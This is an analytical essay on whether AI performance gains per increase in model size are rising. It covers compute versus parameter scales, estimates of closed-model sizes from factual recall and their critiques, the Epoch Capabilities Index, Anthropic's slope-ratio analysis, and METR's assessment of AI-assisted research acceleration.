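In the third row, growth is clearly superlinear in size and clearly sublinear in compute.

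Hu and colleagues trained their models at about this ratio, so the conversion applies to their programming results. On the easy problem, the first two gains (almost 14-fold and nearly 7-fold) were superlinear in compute as well as size, since compute grew by factors of about 9.2 and 4.9. On the hard problem, the threefold gain between 499 and 892 million parameters was superlinear in size but slightly sublinear in compute, which grew by a factor of 3.2. However, that gain is based on very few successes.

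In some model families, counting scale in compute instead of parameters makes no difference. OpenAI trained the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models on the same amount of data, so parameters and training compute both grew by a factor of about 13.5.

Acceleration on a log scale is less sensitive to the choice of axis. If compute grows as the square of size, switching from size to compute stretches the graph sideways but doesn't change which way the curve bends. The bend can change if some models in the family get more data per parameter than others. Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 10%, 20% and 35%. The gain per tenfold increase in size rises from 10 points to 15. If the largest model trained on 200 tokens per parameter and the others on 20, the first step multiplied compute by 100 and the second by 1,000. Both steps gained 5 points per tenfold increase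 in compute, so the acceleration disappears.

Measuring scale by loss changes the shape of the curve even if every model has the same amount of data per parameter. With the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, three successive tenfold increases in size would lower a loss of 3.00 to 2.52, 2.11 and 1.77, with each drop smaller than the last. A score that gains 10 points with each tenfold increase is therefore a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size but bends upward when plotted against loss.

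Loss is a useful measure of scale because models with different sizes and amounts of data can fall on the same curve, as they did for the exam thresholds that Du and colleagues found. But a developer can't set the loss directly. Zhang and colleagues used training compute because they wanted to know what score a developer can expect from a given budget. Someone choosing a model to run on their own computer may care more about its parameter count.

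### Same compute, different sizes

Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. A graph of their scores against model size would suggest that quadrupling the parameters makes a model worse. If the scores are plotted against compute instead, both models have the same horizontal position, so the difference in their scores can't be attributed to compute.

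The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues can distinguish Gopher from Chinchilla even though they used the same compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues put both of its exponents at about one third. When the exponents are equal, the loss due to limited size equals the loss due to limited data at the ideal ratio of data to size. If Chinchilla has that ratio and each loss is set to 1, its total is 2. Gopher's larger size cuts the first loss to 0.63, but its smaller amount of data raises the second to 1.59. Its total is 2.22, which is 11% more avoidable loss than Chinchilla's.

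The same arithmetic separates the effect of size from the effect of data. Doubling Chinchilla's size alone would cut the avoidable loss by about 10%, while doubling its data as well would cut it by 21%. Plotting loss against size for a family of models that scales both together therefore makes the improvement from adding parameters look about twice as large as it is.

Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. They divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, so a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 37 billion. Its size on a graph differs by a factor of about 16 depending on which number the researcher uses.

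For memorised facts, total parameters seem to be a better measure of scale than active parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 41 mixture-of-experts models on obscure facts. The logarithm of total parameters explained 67% of the variation in their scores, compared with 41% for active parameters.

In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) checked an earlier version of the study and agreed that total parameters predict recall better than active parameters do. But they pointed out that most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. When they used recall to predict the size of a model left out of the fit, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones, a much smaller difference. Neither result settles which count is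 better for reasoning.

### A small change in training

Scores can also change a lot when model size and compute barely change. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) created U-PaLM by training PaLM a little further on the same data with a different objective. In half of the extra training, the model read the start of a passage in both directions and then continued it. In the other half, it filled in missing stretches of text.

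The extra training that turned the 540-billion-parameter PaLM into U-PaLM used about 1.3 billion tokens and 0.16% of the original compute. A U-PaLM made from a partly trained PaLM matched the finished PaLM's average score on 26 language tasks with less than half the total compute.

Tay and colleagues also tested 21 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM's scores were fairly flat at 8 and 62 billion parameters, then rose suddenly at 540 billion. At 540 billion, U-PaLM averaged 67.7% on these tasks, compared with PaLM's 64.3%. On some of them, including one on checking facts, the rise appeared in U-PaLM at 62 or even 8 billion parameters, in models about 9 or 68 times smaller.

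Some of that shift may be regression to the mean. Tay and colleagues chose tasks on which the smaller PaLM models had done badly, so the retrained small models would tend to look better even if the new objective did nothing. This is less of a concern for the 26-task average, because they took those tasks from the GPT-3 paper.

The benefit shrank late in training for the 8-billion-parameter model but was still growing at the end for the largest model, although only three checkpoints show that growth. Changing the training objective can therefore make scores rise more steeply with size, as well as raising them overall.

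### Shorter answers

Changing the wording of a test can change how the same models compare. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 points.

Hakim suspected that the large models were talking themselves into mistakes. To test this, Hakim gave three small and four large models the same 115 problems again, with an instruction to answer briefly. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points from 84.4%. On two benchmarks, the lead changed sides:

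| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, usual prompt | Small models' lead, brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| BoolQ (reading) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

The reversals are based on very few problems. The large models' new lead amounts to one problem out of 13 on GSM8K and fewer than two out of 11 on MMLU. Hakim also selected the problems because large models had failed them, so almost any change of prompt might have helped those models. A fairer test would include problems on which the large models originally did better.

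Some of the improvement may come from clearer formatting rather than brevity. On the multiple-choice tests, only the brief prompt included a request for the letter of the answer, and the marking software counted an answer as wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice.

A gain of 26 points on 7.7% of the problems would add only about 2 points to the score on a whole benchmark. Hakim describes the overall narrowing of the gap as an upper bound, because the large models in this experiment were especially prone to long answers. Still, 2 points could matter when comparing consecutive model sizes, where the excess being measured is often only a few points.

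### Longer reasoning

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues examined the opposite change, giving a model more steps in which to reason. In their theorem, a model of size N has a chance r of completing a skill at each step. It needs to succeed only once in t steps, so its overall chance is

S = 1 − (1 − r)^t

The proof assumes that r, the chance per step, increases with model size. It shows that adding steps makes S rise more steeply with size, but only if r is below one half and the number of steps is below 1/r − 1. If r is 5%, for example, the slope grows until about 19 steps, where it is 7.5 times as steep as with one step. With many more steps, the slope shrinks.

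Suppose a small model succeeds at 5% of steps and a larger one at 10%:

| Steps | Small model | Larger model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 points | 2.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 65.1% | 25.0 points | 1.6 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 99.5% | 7.2 points | 1.1 |

Adding steps at first widens the difference in accuracy, measured in points, but always reduces the ratio. Longer reasoning can therefore make accuracy more sensitive to model size without bringing it any closer to superlinear growth.

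The theorem also assumes that failed steps do no harm, which suits a model that can recognise and discard its mistakes. But in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, a single mistake ruined the result, so extra steps lowered the chance of success.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose two further reasons why reasoning might help when a larger model alone no longer does, but they don't formally prove either. A task may need more separate skills than the model has steps, or extra steps may let the model break a hard problem into easier parts. They also conjecture that larger models sometimes do worse because they have learned more skills that seem relevant but aren't needed, an idea they leave for future work.

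Scale can also be measured by the compute used for each answer, which grows with the length of the reasoning. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, plus some that grow with the length of the text and can be ignored when it is short. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore write 10,000 tokens with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model needs for 1,000. If both models are given the same number of tokens, the larger one gets ten times the compute.

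### How large are the leading models?

Acceleration is hard to test for among the leading commercial models because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. Li tried to estimate the sizes from factual recall. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store that fact in its parameters, and larger models can store more facts.

Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from national capitals to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li fitted a straight line to open models' scores against the logarithm of their size, then used the line to estimate each closed model's size from its score. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters.

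Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two main problems. The first was that Li's code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. Wrong answers lost a point, so this mostly helped small models, which guess more often. Without the floor, the average score of models below 1 billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while that of models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

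Without the floor, the fitted line was therefore almost twice as steep. A 10-point lead in score implied a model 2.3 times as large, compared with about 4.8 times as large with the floor.

Second, 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Some, for example, asked about a researcher who shared a name with another. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence don't consider this figure reliable either, and treat the change as evidence that the method depends too much on its settings.

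Li accepted the criticism in a reply to the post, listed the results of other settings, and wrote that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models. Li later revised the paper, removing the penalty for wrong answers and 89 flawed questions. These are some of the estimates for GPT-5.5:

| Method | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|
| Li's original paper | 9.7 trillion |
| Li's reply: penalty, no floor | 1.9 trillion |
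| Benjamin and Lawrence: no floor, flawed questions removed | 1.5 trillion |
| Li's reply: no penalty, fitted only to mixture-of-experts models | 10.4 trillion |
| Li's revised paper | 4.7 trillion (90% range: 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) |

Even the range in the last row may be too narrow, because the fit includes only two data points above 1 trillion parameters.

Refusals also distort the estimates, because declining to answer counts the same as not knowing. For versions of Claude Opus that answer without reasoning first, the revised method gives about 892 billion parameters for Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li doesn't think the models shrank, since the later ones decline to answer more often.

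These errors are too large for comparing consecutive model sizes. Li's 90% range extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. If the errors for two models are independent, an estimated tenfold difference in size could be anywhere from about 2-fold to 50-fold. A 10-point gain between those models could then mean anywhere from 6 to 35 points per tenfold increase in size. The same problem affects claims about how much performance improves with size when they rely on an estimated parameter count for a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

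Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that, for open models of known size, recall rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of size, by 15.9 points per tenfold increase in the revised paper. But the test's design partly produces this pattern. Li sorted questions into tiers using five open models, from 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A question went into a tier if that tier's model answered it correctly and the next smaller one did not. Each of these models should therefore score about one seventh higher than the one before, or roughly 17 points per tenfold increase. The linear trend is thus weak evidence that knowledge itself grows this way.

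Reasoning scores depend much more on a model's release date than recall of obscure facts does. Li compared 30 open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using the developers' published scores. At a fixed size, scores rose by about 2 points for each month later a model was released, while recall barely changed. If a larger model came out six months after a smaller one, about 12 points of its lead on GPQA could come from newer training methods and data instead of size.

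## Does faster progress at the frontier mean rising returns to size?

The best AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before. That doesn't show that each increase in size now brings a larger gain, because this improvement is measured over time rather than against parameter count.

Suppose the leading models gain 10 points on some index for each tenfold increase in size, and they grow tenfold every two years. If better training methods add another 5 points a year, total progress is 10 points a year. Any of three changes could double it:

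| Change | Tenfold increases in size per year | Points per tenfold increase | Points per year from better methods | Total points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Models grow faster | 1.5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Methods improve faster | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Returns to size rise | 0.5 | 30 | 5 | 20 |

The graph over time would look the same in all three cases.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

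A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score near zero on hard tests and later ones near 100% on easy tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that every score follows a logistic formula, which gives an S-shaped curve:

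Score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its ability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

The formula lets us compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Then the hard benchmark is two units more difficult. If model B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is one unit more able than A, even if B was never tested on the easy one. Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about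 a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more able.

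Nothing in the formula refers to dates or model size, so the same scores can be compared with either. Epoch AI's table of scores includes several of Meta's Llama models, whose sizes are public:

| Model | Parameters | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | July 2023 | 113.6 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | April 2024 | 119.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | July 2024 | 125.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | July 2024 | 127.7 |
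| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | December 2024 | 126.9 |

The 70-billion-parameter models gained 13.3 points in 17 months without growing. Within Llama 3.1, 5.8 times as many parameters added only 2.7 points. Five months later, Llama 3.3 nearly made up that difference at the smaller size.

Llama 3.1 also has a version with 8 billion parameters, which scored 115.5. The gain per tenfold increase in size falls from about 10 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters to 3.5 between 70 and 405 billion. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns because the scores are imprecise. The confidence interval for the largest model runs from 114.7 to 131.0.

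### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI first reported that the best score on the index had grown 90% faster since April 2024. A fuller study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared progress on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the human working time of tasks that an AI completes half the time;
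- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and for all other models. A third was a line with a single bend at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upward, ranging from a slight acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

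A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, so the researchers tested the curves on data they hadn't used for fitting. They fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date and predicted the scores of later ones. Then they added one more model and repeated this. Their main comparison used the prediction errors over the six months after each cutoff.

On three of the four measures, progress clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the study can't give a precise growth rate.

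WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes any acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

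Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but developers made several changes within a few months. They spent more compute on each answer, used more reinforcement learning, and trained models to reason at length. All of these can raise scores without adding parameters. The dates also match only roughly, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, five months after the April 2024 break in the index. The study didn't include model size, so it can't show how much of the acceleration came from larger models.

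### Anthropic's slope ratio

A second debate about acceleration began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. In the system card, a report on the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

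Anthropic plotted the scores of its own models against time, keeping only those that beat all its earlier ones. It then chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line before it and another after it, and calculated

Slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it

A ratio of 1 means no change in pace. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The two extremes were:

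| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points per year) | Later slope (points per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The second ratio depends almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview. It came only two months after Opus 4.6, so an error of one point in its score changes the later slope by about 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9.

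Measuring the distance from the earlier trend avoids dividing by such a short time. It resembles a three-size comparison with dates in place of sizes. In the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, was about 1.0 point above it, within the usual error.

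### Why was Mythos Preview above the trend?

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview beat the trend because it could use its extra size. His evidence is that Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the trend line. The comparison is suggestive because the two models came out so close together. But Anthropic hasn't published either model's parameter count, and the models may also differ in training data, methods and compute.

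Even if size explains the whole gap, returns to size needn't have risen. Suppose a tenfold increase in parameters always adds 15 points. A model about 2.4 times as large as the trend predicts would then score 5.8 points above the line. To show rising returns, Anthropic would have to publish the sizes of several similarly trained models and show that the gain per tenfold increase grew.

Compute could also explain a bend in scores, but only if it grew faster than before or Anthropic put an unusually large share of it into one model. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, multiplying compute by four every year adds the same number of points every year, so steady growth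 wouldn't produce a bend.

Anthropic credits better methods for the faster progress. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the research details are sensitive.

Chance and the choice of benchmarks could also explain part of the gap. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has a wide margin of error. Anthropic considered benchmark selection the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable set could have emphasised the model's strengths more or less.

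Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows how much the mix of benchmarks can matter for Anthropic's models. But most generations of Claude have had the advantage in software engineering. A constant advantage raises the whole line without bending it, so the mix of benchmarks would explain the bend only if it favoured Mythos Preview more than earlier models.

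Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also found a jump outside Anthropic's index, at least in cybersecurity. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. This makes it less likely that the jump is pure chance, although progress in cybersecurity may not reflect general reasoning.

Later releases didn't settle the matter straight away. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic then introduced a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that model no more capable overall than Fable 5. From the public models alone, an observer could still think that Mythos Preview was a single step up, followed by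 progress at the old pace.

### METR's assessment

Data on unreleased models make a single step less plausible. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside researchers access to internal benchmark scores and other records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

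On Anthropic's index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests the factors may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

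Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If progress stayed fast after Mythos Preview, one unusually large model can't be the whole explanation.

A series of ever larger models could still produce sustained acceleration. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. Larger models usually take more training compute, so this is evidence against larger models as the main cause.

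METR instead attributed most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI helping with research. It thought other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. This need not contradict Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because AI may have become much more useful to researchers after that model was trained.

The share due to AI depends heavily on how much faster research goes when researchers become more productive. In an internal survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thought this would less than double overall progress, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling progress this way would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

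Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and expects a 40-fold speed-up of research labour to do much more than double progress. It models progress in software, meaning better methods and programs, as

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute fixed, four times as much labour would make software progress 2.1 times as fast. Written as a similar power of productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of only about 0.19, so a fourfold rise in productivity would make progress 1.3 times as fast. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's covers overall progress and the formula covers only software, but the gap is large.

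In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the same formula to challenge the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to buy more research compute too. If labour and research compute both double, the pace of progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would increase it by only 46%. Counting the extra research compute separately, Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

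Both accounts concern how quickly researchers find improvements. Faster research can raise the scores of models of any size, as in the third row of the invented table. It could also help developers get more from large models in particular, but a trend over time can't show whether that happened. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

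### The choice of scale changes the speed-up

These comparisons assume that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Without equal intervals, nobody can tell whether one gain is twice as large as another or whether progress is speeding up. Benchmark scores alone don't provide equal intervals. If three models score 30%, 50% and 70%, the third is probably the best at the skill being tested, but the two 20-point gaps could reflect very different differences in skill.

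The index has this problem too, because its intervals depend on the curve it assumes. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, as does a rise from 50% to 73% or from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves might fit the same scores about as well but give those steps different sizes. The formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and slope.

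METR's time horizon shows how much the scale matters. METR has models attempt tasks, mainly in software, whose length it measures by how long people take to do them. It then fits a curve like this:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one used for the index, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. A steady rise in log h means exponential growth in h.

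Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores track the logarithm of the time horizon closely (R² = 0.85). Their fitted conversion is

Time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Applying it to three OpenAI models puts the same progress on two scales:

| Model | Released | Ability, C | Gain per year | Implied time horizon | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
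| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 0.39 | 46 minutes | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 0.58 | 181 minutes | 211 minutes |

Progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5 when measured in ability units and by nearly 9 in minutes. Both scales rank the models in the same order, but another scale with the same ranking could widen the gap between GPT-4 and o1 enough that progress would slow down.

Treating minutes as units of ability gives odd results. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719, so on that scale one update added more ability than all earlier AI research combined. The time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. A schoolchild might recall a multiplication fact in a second and need months of study to solve a graduate problem, but few people would say the graduate problem takes millions of times more ability.

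### Could the 2024 acceleration be an artefact?

Progress on both the index and the time horizon sped up in 2024. Both also began to rely on a different kind of test around then, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation of the speedup.

Many of the benchmarks added to the index since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Their fitted slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks, and may still be too low because the fitting method pulls unusual slopes towards a common value. If a benchmark's true slope is 2 but the fit gives 1.5, a rise in score from 50% to 88% looks like a gain of 1.33 units when the true gain is 1. Steady progress would then seem to speed up when the new benchmarks became important.

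The time horizon combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. A long task may require many short actions that must all succeed, so scores on it can rise steeply, as with exact-match scoring. Scores began to rise faster after models had passed about a quarter of METR's tasks, roughly where the very short tasks run out. *METR Time Horizons* also warns that the faster trend could be an artefact of the tasks METR chooses to measure.

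The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this explanation, because that index comes from a single benchmark. But the result fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, that recent training hasn't targeted such tasks. Rescoring old and new models on one fixed set of tasks with a wide range of difficulty would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Testing forecasts without a universal scale

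A forecast can be useful without a true scale of ability. Suppose an employer wants to know when an AI will complete half of a certain set of 40-hour programming tasks. The date is the same on any scale that preserves the order of time horizons, such as minutes or their logarithm, because a model crosses the target on all those scales at once.

The predicted date for a 40-hour time horizon depends on which trend is used. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon has doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months on the original trend. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes in February 2026, and reaching 40 hours from there would take about 1.7 doublings. That would happen in August 2026 on the faster trend and in February 2027 on the slower one.

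Epoch AI's study ran a similar test by checking each curve against later models. On three measures, forecasts that allowed for acceleration would have been more accurate than forecasts that assumed constant progress. That finding holds for those measures however ability itself has grown. The choice of scale can still affect which curve has the smallest average error, because on a logarithmic scale an error of 100 minutes counts for much more when the time horizon is short.

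Such tests need tasks that stay fixed, matter to someone and remain hard enough. The last condition is becoming difficult to meet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The same approach would work for model size. A developer could choose a set of reasoning problems, train models of several sizes in the same way and, before training the largest, predict how many of the problems it will solve. Ruan and colleagues came close when they published their curves before testing newer models, but they predicted from scores on other tests, not from size. Applying the method to the leading commercial models would require their developers to publish parameter counts and train smaller models in the same way.
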